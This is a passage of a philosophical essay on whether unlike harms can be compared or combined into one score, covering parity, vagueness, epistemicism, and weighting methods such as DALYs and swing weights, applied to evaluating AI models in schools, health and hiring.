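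Elson adds that if the boundary is sharp, one particular sculptor is comparable with Mozart and the next is not. Chang's principle rules this out, so anyone who believes in a sharp boundary will reject it. Chang would have to defend the principle in some other way, and the chain would then add nothing. Henrik Andersson similarly argues in *Parity and Comparability* (2016) that Chang may be begging the question by assuming the principle, and that it severely limits the space for incomparability. The limit is severe because a chain can start almost anywhere if very good instances of one value are almost always comparable with very poor instances of another.

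Chang could reply that she allows for incomparability wherever people cannot balance the relevant respects. But her opponents dispute whether people can balance salary against working conditions, or learning against employment.

Boot makes this point with numbers. Career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, and career B scores 5 and 10. Career C scores 1 and 5, so it is worse than B in both respects, and comparing them doesn't require weighing salary against environment. If C's salary rises one point at a time until it matches A's, C becomes better than B in salary once it passes 5, but remains worse in environment. Changing salary alone has then made the comparison require the weighing that Raz thinks impossible.

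Chang could start instead with a career that already pays slightly more than B. Boot replies that if the difference is a few cents, people can ignore it and compare only the working environments. That comparison would not show whether they could weigh a large difference in pay. Even if the difference were large enough to matter and B were still clearly better, reason would favour B at the start of the chain and neither career at the end. Several philosophers take it as a sign of incomparability when reason permits either choice, so something relevant may have changed along the chain.

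Boot's objection is strong against the chain of harms, because one lost day of algebra is negligible next to a wrongful rejection, while 12 lost weeks are not. But people can also compare unlike harms when neither is negligible. Falling 12 weeks behind is a real loss, but clearly less bad than dying because of a chatbot's advice. Boot suggests that in such cases the smaller difference may be insignificant beside the larger one. That judgment already requires comparing the size of two unlike harms.

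The chaining argument therefore does not prove that parity exists, because someone who believes in incomparability can consistently reject its principle. The objections do not refute parity either. Elson says explicitly that he has not shown it to be false, and Boot aims to challenge Chang's argument, not to prove that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. The objections also leave the argument's starting point intact, since Elson treats the comparison between Mozart and Talentlessi as uncontroversial. An evaluator who finds that neither of two harms is worse and that they are not equally bad should not yet call them incomparable, but she has no proof that they are on a par either.

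Boot doubts that the difference between parity and incomparability would matter in practice. Whether two options are on a par or incomparable, it is rationally permissible to choose either. Defenders of either view also have to explain what is wrong with a series of permissible choices that leaves someone with less than she started with. For example, a woman might give up a well-paid legal career for a musical one, and later give up the musical career for the same legal career at a lower salary. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang distinguishes three senses of "rationally permissible" to show that parity has a practical role that incomparability cannot fill. Boot answers that someone facing incomparable options has just as much reason to take earlier choices into account.

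Boot's doubt is partly justified for anyone publishing a harm score, because on either view a score is wrong if it places the student's setback above, below or level with the applicant's rejection. The two views differ when someone has to choose, because Chang thinks one shouldn't flip a coin between options that are on a par.

### Machines that stop and ask

Chang has applied these ideas to AI for several years. In the New Statesman (2021), she objected that AI treats values as quantities and assumes that either one of two options is better or both are equally good. She has since developed this objection into a proposal for building machines that make decisions. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang described two mistakes in AI design.

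One approach is to use something non-evaluative as a proxy for a value. For example, an employer wants the best candidate, and a hiring algorithm looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current employees. It may then mark down good applicants because they differ from those employees. Chang argues that no such proxy can stand in for a value across a wide range of circumstances, and wants developers to build small, specialised systems that work directly with facts about value. The hiring example supports only part of this argument. It shows that a proxy can fail badly, but other proxies could still work well enough for a limited purpose.

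The other mistake is to accept the trichotomy thesis. Designers often weight several criteria and adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable. A machine built this way will rank one candidate above the other or rate them equal, even if they are on a par. Chang thinks people can instead commit to an option, which gives them a new reason to choose it, or drift into it without commitment. A machine might predict what someone would commit to, but it cannot make the commitment for them.

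So Chang proposes that in a hard choice "a machine should halt its processing and await human input" (quoted in Wang). *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project, led by Chang, that uses simplified models to design such systems. A recruitment system would compare most applicants by itself and refer hard choices to the hiring committee. The committee would then say which values matter most, and its answer would also change how the algorithm works in future. According to ANU's announcement of Chang's August 2026 lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and Value Alignment*, work is under way on both symbolic systems and systems based on large language models.

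In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, published in 2026, an interviewer put it to Chang that the damage might seem limited if machines go wrong only in hard choices. She replied with the example of well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child ends up living the parents' version of his life. This is a good reason not to let a machine choose someone's career, but less clearly a reason to interrupt one that is choosing between two delivery routes.

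Wang argues that a self-driving car may face many hard choices, and that handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. Wang adds that people have relied for decades on ordinary computer programs that cannot recognise hard choices. Wang also rejects Chang's rule against settling hard choices with a coin flip, and sees nothing wrong with using one to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Wang complains that Chang does not say which kinds of AI she means, which matters because an advanced language model can already tell a user that a choice is hard and explain why.

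Wang does agree that machines should sometimes recognise hard choices and, following Hájek and Rabinowicz, suggests how they could. A system could contain several reward models, each giving slightly different but acceptable weights to the same objectives. When all the models rank the same option first, the system takes it. Otherwise, it treats the choice as hard. This would flag fewer cases than a system that stops whenever each option is better in some respect. As Wang points out, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake each have some advantage the other lacks, but the choice between them is not hard. Wang offers the idea as a conceptual sketch and has not tested it.

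Chang's proposals concern the decisions machines make, but some of her reasoning may also apply to the scores people give machines. For example, the number of qualified applicants a model rejects is a non-evaluative proxy for injustice, and it will mislead if some rejections are honest mistakes and others result from discrimination. An evaluator could also follow the recruitment system's example by marking the student's setback and the applicant's rejection as a hard comparison, rather than forcing an order on them, and leaving the decision to the school board or employer choosing a model.

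It is less clear that commitment could settle such a comparison. When a woman commits to philosophy, she gives herself a reason to pursue it, and she is the one who lives with the result. A school board that commits to protecting learning may gain a reason to choose one model over another. But the applicant whom that model rejects has made no such commitment, and the board's decision does not reduce his loss.

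## The view that apparent failures of comparison are vagueness or ignorance

Raz and Chang agree that sometimes neither of two harms is worse, yet they are not equally bad. Many other philosophers think that even in the hardest cases, either one harm is worse or the two are equally bad, and that we can't say which because "worse" is vague or because we don't know enough.

### "Worse" as a vague word

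A word is vague if it has borderline cases, as "bald" and "rich" do. The philosopher John Broome argues in Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022) that hard comparisons are borderline cases of "better than". The same argument applies to "worse than".

Broome relies on supervaluationism, a theory on which people could make a vague word precise in several ways, called sharpenings, without misusing it. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. Suppose each sharpening of "worse" makes the applicant's wrongful rejection exactly as bad as some length of setback in algebra, and that these lengths run from nine to 15 weeks. A 30-week setback is then definitely worse than the rejection. A 12-week setback is worse on some sharpenings, less bad on others and equally bad on one. So one of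 the three standard relations definitely holds, but it is indeterminate which one.

This gives Broome's side a reply to the small improvement argument, which begins with the premise that neither the 12-week setback nor the rejection is worse. The 12-week setback is worse on a sharpening that equates the rejection with a ten-week setback, and the rejection is worse on one that equates it with a 14-week setback. The premise is true only on a sharpening that equates the rejection with exactly 12 weeks, but then an 11-week setback is less bad than the rejection, which the argument denies. So every sharpening makes at least one premise false. On this view, people accept all the premises because they confuse "neither is worse" with "neither is definitely worse".

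The vagueness explanation also needs fewer assumptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, it is natural to accept that evaluative words are vague, so there may be no need to posit incomparability or a fourth relation as well. But vagueness and incomparability could both exist, and Raz thought they did, so Broome needs a further argument to show that vagueness rules out the other two.

### The collapsing principle

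Broome's best-known argument uses his collapsing principle. Applied to harms, it holds that if X is definitely not worse than Y, but it is not definite that Y is no worse than X, then Y is definitely worse than X. Broome finds it puzzling how Y could fail to be worse when it has some claim to be the worse harm and X has none.

Suppose, as Raz or Chang might, that the 12-week setback and the rejection are definitely unranked, so that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. The argument against this runs as follows:

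1. "Worse" is vague, so there is no exact length at which setbacks become worse than the rejection. Some setback longer than 12 weeks, say one of 25 weeks, is a borderline case.
2. The rejection is definitely not worse than the 12-week setback, so it is definitely not worse than the 25-week setback, which is a greater loss.
3. By the collapsing principle, the 25-week setback is definitely worse than the rejection.
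4. But then it is not a borderline case, which contradicts the first step.

If the principle is true, the 12-week setback and the rejection cannot be definitely unranked.

Luke Elson, who criticised Chang's chaining argument, has a counterexample to the principle. He prefers to holiday in large countries, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definite that France is no better than Ireland. By the principle, France is then definitely better than Ireland. But France can be better only if it is large, so it would have to be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. The principle leads to a contradiction, so it is false.

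Broome now accepts this, although he thinks the example works only because all the countries that are not large are equally good, which is unusual. Erik Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, proposed a weaker principle, under which the same conditions imply only that Y is definitely either worse than X or equally bad. Elson's holiday example is not a counterexample to this principle, because France is definitely at least as good a destination as Ireland.

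The weaker principle would still rule out unranked harms. Suppose setbacks of 24 and 25 weeks are both borderline cases. The principle then implies that the 24-week setback is definitely at least as bad as the rejection. The 25-week setback is worse than the 24-week one, so it is definitely worse than the rejection, which contradicts the assumption that it is borderline. But Broome declines to use the weaker principle, because he sees no independent reason to believe it once the original has failed. He still thinks the original may be true in ordinary cases and counts it as some evidence for his view.

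Elson agrees with Broome that hard comparisons are a matter of vagueness.

### Degrees of worse, and a sequence of choices

In his 2022 chapter, Broome relies more on the observation that hard comparisons seem to come in degrees. A 14-week setback seems closer than a ten-week one to being worse than the rejection. Vagueness explains this, since the longer setback is worse than the rejection on more sharpenings. If both setbacks were definitely unranked with the rejection, they would compare to it in exactly the same way. Broome admits that something other than vagueness could explain the degrees, so this evidence is inconclusive too.

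He then argues that degrees help solve the puzzle of the woman who left law for music and returned to law at a lower salary. His own example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must decide during the Second World War whether to stay in France with his mother or join the Free French in Britain. On the first day the student turns down a fairly safe passage and stays. On the second day only a more dangerous passage is available, and he takes it. If staying is definitely unranked with both passages, each choice was permissible, even though he could have taken the safer passage.

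If "better" is vague, he definitely made a mistake, because on every sharpening either the safe passage was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous passage. There may be no answer to which of the two choices was the mistake.

### Whether a stipulation can settle the matter

Chang's chapter in the same collection develops her earlier test, by which people can settle a borderline case of baldness arbitrarily but not a hard comparison. Some critics attribute this difference to how much is at stake. Chang replies with a low-stakes example, in which a primary school teacher can't say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. The teacher can decide to call Timmy's painting more beautiful than Tommy's, but that doesn't settle how the paintings compare.

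Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) give the strongest reply in *The case for comparability*. "Good career" is vague, since it is hard to believe that a single cent could make a career good. They see no reason to think that people can stipulate where good careers begin but not which of two careers is better.

Applied to harms, Chang's test may show only that some vague words matter more to us than "bald" does. If an agency decreed that one wrongful rejection equals 12 lost weeks of algebra, a parent could accept this as a rule for the agency's reports and still ask whether it was right, which makes the test convincing at first. But the parent could ask the same about a rule that every setback of ten weeks or more is serious, and "serious" is surely a vague word.

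### A ranking that nobody knows

Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, explain vagueness as ignorance. They hold that a man stops being bald at an exact number of hairs, although nobody can find out what that number is. If "worse" works the same way, the applicant's rejection is exactly as bad as a setback of one particular length. Suppose that length is 13 weeks. Then the 12-week setback is less bad than the rejection, and the first premise of the small improvement argument is false. On this view, the argument's defenders wrongly conclude that the two harms have no ranking, when in fact nobody knows the ranking.

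This is different from ordinary ignorance. An evaluator who doesn't know whether the rejected applicant had savings can ask him. The epistemicist claims that she might still be unable to rank the two harms after learning all such facts.

Andersson and Herlitz object in their introduction that in hard cases "the problem is not lack of knowledge". Asking friends or experts will not settle whether hearing matters more than speaking. Chang's patient might know exactly how the week of pain and the year of headache would feel and still be unable to say which is worse, and it is hard to see what fact she could be missing.

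An epistemicist can answer that someone who has counted every hair on a man's head also has all the ordinary facts, and may still not know whether he is bald. The objection shows that more research would not help, but not that there is no ranking. Still, something has to make the rejection as bad as 13 weeks rather than 13 weeks and a day. For "bald", an epistemicist can say that the way people use the word sets the cutoff, but it is harder to believe that the way people use words determines how much a lost job matters.

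Epistemicism also does not prove that every pair of harms has a ranking, though it removes one reason for believing that some pairs have none. There could be an exact but unknown length at which setbacks stop being comparable with the rejection.

### The case from ordinary language

Dorr and colleagues try to supply such a reason. They argue that every comparative expression, including "better", "funnier" and "healthier", obeys a principle they call comparability, which says that if two things can each be assessed for some quality, one has at least as much of it as the other. The number four can't be assessed for tastiness, so the principle doesn't apply to it there. They count things on a par as incomparable, so their thesis rules out parity too.

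The simplest evidence offered for this view is an inference people make all the time. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, they infer that Kyle's is better. But if two papers could be incomparable, the first claim could be true and the second false. People don't reason this way with every relation. For example, they know that a carburettor isn't part of a computer, but they don't infer that the computer is part of the carburettor.

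An opponent could say that anyone who compares two papers assumes they are comparable. But suppose Taylor's paper is better written than Kyle's and contains more mistakes. A teacher can still say that even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, Taylor will only get an A-minus for the course. Nobody would object that the teacher has wrongly assumed the papers are comparable. An opponent could also say that the inference seems valid because it works in most cases. Dorr and colleagues reply that most food is not pecan pie, yet nobody thinks that being food implies not being pecan pie.

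Their other main argument starts from the principle that a good thing is better than a thing that is not good. Take Raz's musician and imagine a series of careers as a clarinettist, each paying $10 a year less than the one before. If the small improvement argument works for one pair of neighbouring careers, it should work for all of them, so for each pair there is some legal career that is unranked with both. The careers at the top of the series are good and those at the bottom are not, so at some point a good career is next to one that is not good. If the legal career for that pair is good, it is better than the lower-paid musical career. If it is not good, the higher-paid musical career is better than it. Either way, it is ranked against one of the two, which contradicts the claim that it is unranked with both.

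Someone who believes in incomparability could say that good careers are incomparable only with other good ones. But a difference of $10 seems no more important at the boundary of "good" than anywhere else in the series, and similar principles for "very good" and "extremely good" would each create another such boundary. The alternative is to reject the principle, as Johan Gustafsson has done for "good". The principle might seem obvious only because people think of clearly good and clearly bad careers, but Dorr and colleagues point out that people also accept it as a generalisation, for example that any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't.

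*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlson, 2024) answers the arguments based on this principle and defends the possibility of incomparability. Its reply concerns that principle, so an opponent of comparability still has to answer the inference about Taylor's and Kyle's papers. The inference is good evidence of how people talk, but it is good evidence about value only as far as we can trust ordinary speech in cases that speakers rarely consider. Most philosophers do trust ordinary speech when they accept that "better than" is transitive, and Dorr and colleagues can fairly ask why they shouldn't trust it here too.

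A companion paper, *Consequences of comparability* (2021), concludes that there is almost always one thing that we ought to do, though it acknowledges that this may seem absurd. If so, a school board facing a hard choice between two models nearly always has one option it ought to take, even if it is vague which.

If the principle about good things also holds for "serious", an evaluator who labels one incident serious and another not serious has ranked them, even if one happened in a school and the other in a hospital. The ranking follows only if the label means the same thing in both places. Dorr and colleagues discuss a $6 coffee that is expensive and a $7 sandwich that is not, because "expensive" means expensive for a coffee in the first case and expensive for a sandwich in the second. Similarly, an incident that is serious by a school's standards may be less bad than one a hospital would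 call moderate.

Comparability also does not guarantee a winner when a comparison joins several qualities with "and". Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* may be more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, so neither is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Dorr and colleagues exclude such phrases from their thesis. Likewise, neither of the invented models A and B does at least as well as the other in education, health and employment. The thesis implies only that one of them is at least as harmful overall as the other, if "harmful overall" has a single meaning.

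### When even a huge improvement does not help

A vague word can easily hide the effect of a small improvement. In a talk at Stockholm University, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou considered a version of the argument with a huge improvement instead. For example, a student's setback might shrink from 40 weeks to ten, and people might still be unable to say whether it is worse than some other harm.

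Vagueness could explain this if the sharpenings differ enough. If some sharpenings equate the other harm with eight weeks and others with 45, both setbacks are borderline cases. Words that depend on several criteria may well have borderlines this wide. Dorr and colleagues quote an example from Hans Kamp, in which Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. Smith could become even better at mathematics, and it could still be unsettled which of them is cleverer.

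Vagueness would be a less plausible explanation if no improvement, however large, could settle the comparison. Its defenders might then have to accept two ways of making "worse" precise, one on which a certain injustice outweighs any amount of lost learning and another on which it does not. These look more like rival moral views than clarifications of one word.

Andreou concludes that there seems to be a way around the huge improvement argument too, and suggests that if any options are incomparable, the interesting difficulty lies within at least one of them, which resists classification as positive, negative or fairly neutral. For example, a chatbot might persuade a lonely man to give up drinking and also to stop seeing his friends, and it may be impossible to say whether the overall change was good, bad or roughly neutral. Evaluators who subtract benefits from harms will meet more cases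 like this than those who keep a profile of harms alone, because every entry in such a profile is negative.

### What a score could get right

If Raz or Chang is right about the 12-week setback and the rejection, any score that ranks one above the other is wrong. If the epistemicist is right, one ranking is correct but nobody knows which, so a score could be correct only by luck. On Broome's view, the score is correct on some sharpenings and incorrect on others, so an evaluator who publishes it has picked one of several admissible rankings and should say so. She can report without that warning that a 30-week setback is worse than the rejection, because this is true on every sharpening.

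None of this shows that any score now in use is correct. An evaluator who counts each incident as one unit treats a student's missing a single lesson as equivalent to a qualified applicant's losing a job. That equivalence is far outside the range of nine to 15 weeks and would be wrong on every sharpening.

A complete ranking would not be enough to justify adding harms either. Even if someone discovered that one rejection was exactly as bad as 13 lost weeks, two rejections might not be as bad as one student losing 26 weeks, because the second 13 weeks might do that student more damage than the first.

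## The case for building a common measure with weights

Health ministries, transport departments and courts routinely compare very different losses. Few claim to have found a natural unit of badness, but they set rates of exchange between losses because they have to make decisions. Someone who wants a single harm score can do the same without first settling whether Raz, Chang or Broome is right about incommensurability.

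### Stated and hidden weights

A health ministry with a fixed budget cannot fund everything. If it counts cases of liver failure for one programme and cases of measles for another, it cannot tell which does more good for the money. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, use this example to explain why health economists convert both results into one measure of health. They add that the ministry still faces the trade-off if it avoids the measure, because it will fund one programme and not the other.

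A ministry that never states its weights may also contradict itself. Suppose it must choose twice in one year between repairing a tutoring model and a health adviser, and every repair costs the same. In March it repairs the tutoring model, which spares 100 students a lost term, when repairing the health adviser would have spared five patients a delay in care. In September other officials repair the health adviser, which spares four patients a delay, when repairing the tutoring model would have spared 150 students a lost term. Each decision looks defensible, but if the ministry had made the opposite choice both times, it would have spared 150 students and five patients instead of 100 students and four patients, for the same money.

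The March decision makes sense only if one delay is no worse than 20 lost terms, and the September decision only if one delay is at least as bad as 37.5 lost terms. Any fixed exchange rate between delays and lost terms would have ruled out one of the two decisions. Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, calls the loss from such inconsistent decisions "value leakage". In his example, each pair of decisions wastes $10, so an agency that makes a thousand such pairs wastes $10,000.

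This is a good argument for having a rate, but it does not support any particular one. A ministry that treated one delayed patient as equal to one lost term would be consistent, but most people would think it was wrong.

Weights can also be useful without corresponding to anything in nature. When a university counts exams for 60 percent of a degree and coursework for 40 percent, it is deciding what the degree should reward. Students can argue with that decision because the university publishes it.

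### Disability-adjusted life years

The World Bank introduced the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, in its 1993 World Development Report. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. An older measure, the quality-adjusted life year or QALY, counts gains instead, and one QALY is a year in perfect health. The basic formula for DALYs is

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability.

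For the first part, analysts multiply the number of deaths at each age by the years people of that age could still expect to live. For the second, they multiply the number of people with a condition by how long they live with it and by a disability weight. The weight runs from zero for full health to one for a state as bad as being dead.

The Global Burden of Disease study, the main user of the measure, covered 375 diseases and injuries in its 2023 edition. According to *The burden of brain disorders in Norway*, which uses that edition, the study's weights come from surveys in which tens of thousands of ordinary people read short descriptions of health states. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) explains how researchers turn the answers into numbers. It combined responses from 30,230 people in earlier surveys, held in five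 countries and online, with those of 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden.

Each respondent read about two imaginary people and chose the healthier one, so nobody had to assign a number to a condition such as deafness. The researchers inferred the distance between two health states from how much people disagreed, treating the states as close if respondents split evenly and far apart if nearly everyone chose the same person. They then used a regression to place all the states on one scale. To fix zero and one on that scale, they also asked people to compare the benefits of life-saving programmes with those of programmes that prevent illness or disability.

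Raz could object to inferring how far apart two states are in badness from how much respondents disagree about them. Respondents might split evenly because the two states are almost equally bad, or because neither is worse and yet they are not equal. The regression treats both cases as near-equality.

To see the measure at work, suppose a chatbot tells three people with bacterial meningitis that they have flu, and they reach hospital too late. One dies at an age when she could have expected another 45 years. The other two lose all their hearing and live for another 40 years. Salomon and colleagues give complete hearing loss a weight of 0.215, so the calculation is:

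- Years of life lost: 1 × 45 = 45
- Years lived with disability: 2 × 0.215 × 40 = 17.2
- Total: 62.2 DALYs

This counts the whole future loss at once, which suits a judgement about what one model caused. The Global Burden of Disease study instead counts each year of disability in the year people live through it.

The total depends heavily on how the survey describes deafness. In the 2010 edition, the weight for complete hearing loss was only 0.033, and the same three patients would have produced 47.6 DALYs. For the later survey, researchers added the effects of social isolation to the description, and the weight rose more than sixfold. The woman's death counted as much as 34 people losing their hearing for 40 years under the old weight, and as much as about five under the new one.

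DALYs capture much of what matters in delayed care, including early death, pain and lasting disability. They leave out a delay that causes weeks of fear but no illness. As Turner and colleagues explain, the weights have been meant to measure only loss of health since 2010, and critics think this undervalues conditions such as blindness, which may greatly change a person's life without making them ill. It is debatable whether a deaf person's isolation belongs in such a measure.

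DALYs are nearly useless for the other two contexts. A student who falls a term behind in algebra has lost no healthy life. If an applicant becomes depressed after a wrongful rejection, the depression counts, but the lost job and the unfairness do not. An evaluator who used DALYs as an overall harm score would give almost every tutoring model a perfect result.

### Money and life satisfaction

Money covers more kinds of harm. Economists usually value a lower risk of death by what people will pay for it. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life, although nobody has agreed to give up their life for that amount.

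This figure can represent the fatal risks of delayed care, although richer people can pay more for the same safety. It doesn't apply to a lost term or a rejected application, where nobody's life is at risk. An economist could also ask what people would pay to avoid those harms. But an economist who asks a woman how much she would pay to avoid discrimination by an employer is assuming that she has to buy fair treatment. If the economist asks instead how much compensation she would accept, she may name a far larger sum or refuse to name one.

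Lost lifetime earnings suit the other two contexts better. If the rejected applicant spends three months in a job that pays $1,500 a month less, he loses $4,500. A student who learns less may earn less for decades. But the applicant's loss is $4,500 whether the rejection was an honest mistake or an act of discrimination, and earnings don't measure what the student would have enjoyed or understood through algebra. In health, a fatal delay counts as no loss under this method if the patient has retired.

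The educational figure also depends on how much the analyst discounts future losses. Turner and colleagues report that health guidelines in different countries generally recommend rates between 1.5 and 5 percent a year for health effects. If an analyst applied those rates to wages, a loss of $10,000 in 30 years would count as about $6,400 today at the lowest rate and $2,300 at the highest. The applicant's loss falls within a few months, so it would hardly change. The choice of discount rate can therefore nearly triple the weight of a lost term relative to a wrongful rejection, even if nobody chose the rate with schools in mind.

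Turner and colleagues mention a broader alternative to the QALY, the wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY). One WELLBY is usually one point on a zero-to-ten scale of life satisfaction, for one person, for one year. If the applicant's satisfaction falls from seven to six for three months, he loses a quarter of a WELLBY. That loss includes his boredom in the worse job and his lower confidence, which can't be measured by earnings, and it can include the fear that a delay in care causes.

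Life satisfaction is a poor guide to lost learning, since a student who lets a chatbot do her exercises may be more satisfied that year. It also misses injustice that the victim never discovers. If a model rejects a woman's job application because of her sex and she finds an equally good job the next day, her satisfaction may not change. People also adapt to harm. Turner and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman's observation that people who become paraplegic suffer badly at first but less as time passes, whereas outsiders tend to expect the misery to last. An analyst who adds WELLBYs must also assume that a rise from three to four is worth as much as a rise from seven to eight, although respondents may have used the scale only to rank their levels of satisfaction.

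### Swing weights

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's classic *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) has the people responsible for a decision build a value model from their own judgements, rather than look for one quantity behind every harm. The simplest such model is a weighted sum of ratings, with weights that add up to one. Each rating covers one kind of harm and runs from zero for the worst result under consideration to one for the best. Analysts have a careful method for finding the weights, called swing weighting.

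Imagine a city that wants one AI supplier for its schools, clinics and job centres. Its officials could proceed as follows:

1. For each kind of harm, they write down the worst and the best rate among the offers.
2. They imagine an offer that is worst on everything and ask which single rate they would most like to move, or swing, from worst to best. They choose delayed care and give that swing 100 points.
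3. They rate the other swings against it. The swing in lost terms seems half as valuable, so it gets 50 points, and so does the swing in wrongful rejections.
4. They divide each number by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.
5. They work out what the weights imply for single cases and revise them if the result seems wrong.

| Harm per 100,000 uses | Worst offer | Best offer | Points for the swing | Points per case avoided |
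|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who lose a term | 450 | 50 | 50 | 0.125 |
| Patients who delay care | 12 | 2 | 100 | 10 |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 60 | 10 | 50 | 1 |

If each case avoided within a row is worth the same, one delayed patient counts as much as ten rejected applicants or 80 lost terms. An official who thinks 80 is too high can now object to that figure.

These officials might tell a reporter that health matters twice as much to them as education, since they gave health 100 points and education 50. That ratio is meaningless without the range of outcomes across the offers, because the same ratio can imply very different trades between delays in care and lost terms. Suppose every offer had caused either two or three delays in care. If the officials kept the two-to-one ratio, one delay would count as much as 800 lost terms. If the offers had ranged from two delays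 to 102, one delay would count as much as eight lost terms.

The same thing happens when an evaluator rescales test results by their range, as the OECD handbook describes, but keeps the weights the same. Adding one terrible health adviser to the test widens the range, so every delay in care counts for less, although nobody has changed their mind about how much delays matter.

The model can represent the student whose second 13 lost weeks do her more damage than the first, because the officials can let the rating fall faster as losses grow. Interactions between harms are harder to represent, because a simple sum requires the trade-off rate between any two harms to stay the same whatever happens to the third. Suppose the job centres' screening model penalises gaps in school records. A lost term then does more damage in a city where the screening model rejects more people, so the officials cannot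 set the trade-off rate between lost terms and delayed care without knowing how often it wrongly rejects people.

*‘Real-world’ priority setting for service improvement in English primary care* reviews complaints in health policy that such exercises turn a complex social process into a mechanical one, rely on arbitrary metrics and overlook how participants may game the result. Officials who want a certain supplier could indeed choose points that favour it. They could also favour it in an unstructured meeting, but then there would be no table for others to check.

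### Objections to cost-benefit analysis, and replies

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues, in Chang's summary, that no monetary scale can precisely measure pristine beaches, love relationships or civil rights, so cost-benefit analysis is the wrong way to value them. Sunstein and Anderson both think people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. For example, we use a hammer, admire a painting and respect a colleague. On this view, an analyst who prices all three treats these different kinds of value as different amounts of the same kind.

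Chang replies that weighing costs against benefits requires only that they be comparable. Comparability is enough for officials choosing between two policies, but not for anyone who publishes a single score that adds different harms together.

Those who favour a sum can instead restrict what goes into it. The city could refuse any screening model that discriminates by sex or race, however well it performs otherwise, and then weigh only the errors that remain. The weights would apply to small changes in the number of errors, not to the worth of any applicant. This answers much of the objection, but part of it still applies to the measures being summed. Turner and colleagues point out that QALYs assign less value to extending the life of someone in poor health than to extending that of someone in good health. A disabled patient could reasonably take that as a judgement about her life.

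The philosopher Nicolas Espinoza has argued that people sometimes cannot compare risks. An official might think that a one-in-10,000 chance that a patient delays cancer treatment is neither better nor worse than a one-in-50 chance that a student loses a term, and still think so if the student's risk fell to one in 51. Multiplying each harm by its probability doesn't help, because the official first needs a value for each harm.

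Economists usually answer that people accept rates of exchange between risks and other goods all the time, for example when they take a dangerous job for higher pay. But a person who cannot rank two jobs still has to take one, and her choice does not reveal a rate of exchange. Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability* (2017), quotes Raz's warning that choices in such cases are "a very incomplete and misleading clue to people's valuations".

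A better reply is to use a range of rates. The student's risk is greater if a delay in cancer treatment is less than 200 times as bad as a lost term. An official who finds any rate from 100 to 400 acceptable therefore can't say which risk is greater. If the student's risk were one in ten, it would be greater at every rate in that range, and the official could say so without choosing one.

Boot thinks the ranges may be too wide for this to help in public policy. He imagines 1,000 patients and enough money to treat 500. Half are severely ill and would each gain one QALY. The rest are less ill and would each gain two. Treating the severely ill yields 500 QALYs, and treating the less ill yields 1,000. Boot finds neither policy better. He then doubles the yield from treating the less ill to 2,000 QALYs, and thinks it plausible that this is still not better than treating the severely ill. So the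 two original policies cannot have been even roughly equal.

Boot supports this with a study by the health economist Erik Nord, who asked people how much total benefit they would give up to put the worst-off first. Their answers implied weights that differed by a factor of 70. The economist Amartya Sen sees no problem in choosing between unlike values when our weights are clear enough, but Boot replies that it is unclear what the weights should be in the cases he discusses. He concludes that whichever way we decide, we act against reasons that have not been outweighed.

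As Boot acknowledges, disagreement does not prove that there is no right weight. People whose weights differ by a factor of 70 can still agree on some decisions. If their rates between students and patients ran from ten lost terms per delay to 700, all of them would agree that sparing 1,000 lost terms matters more than sparing one delay. When a trade-off falls within that range, they will disagree, and the ministry still has to decide. Boot is right that it cannot tell the losing side that their reasons were weaker, but unlike a ministry that decided by intuition, it can tell them which rate it used and apply the same rate to the next group.

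Herlitz objects, from within healthcare priority setting, that a single measure can rank options inaccurately. He compares two treatments that each improve quality of life for eight years. Treatment P adds ten years of life and improves quality by 0.2, so it yields 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.6 QALYs. Treatment Q adds eight years and improves quality by 0.5, so it yields 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 12 and ranks higher. But if neither treatment is better and they are not equal, this ranking is wrong, as a score that ranked the student's setback against the applicant's rejection would be. Herlitz argues that no change to a single measure can correct this error, whereas researchers can correct a problem such as a badly worded survey.

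An analyst could report both dimensions and rule out only treatments that are clearly worse, such as one that matches Q in quality but adds seven years instead of eight. Herlitz sees problems with that approach too, because it allows value leakage and leaves officials with several acceptable options, among which they may choose out of prejudice. He also considers keeping a single measure that respects every ranking that definitely holds and fills in the rest, much as a sharpening does for a vague word. This stops the leakage, but several such measures will be available, and nothing about value gives a reason to prefer one.

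In *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* (2023), Herlitz suggests that once officials have discarded the options that the values rule out, collective commitments could settle the choice among the rest. Someone who favours weights can borrow this idea and let a community commit to one of the acceptable measures. The ranking of P and Q would still depend partly on the community's choice.

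### Eliciting a weight, justifying it and measuring something real

Eliciting a weight, justifying it, and measuring something that existed before the analyst asked about it are separate tasks, and an analyst can do the earlier ones without the later ones. The arguments for a common measure support the claim that weights can be elicited and justified much better than the claim that they measure something that already existed.

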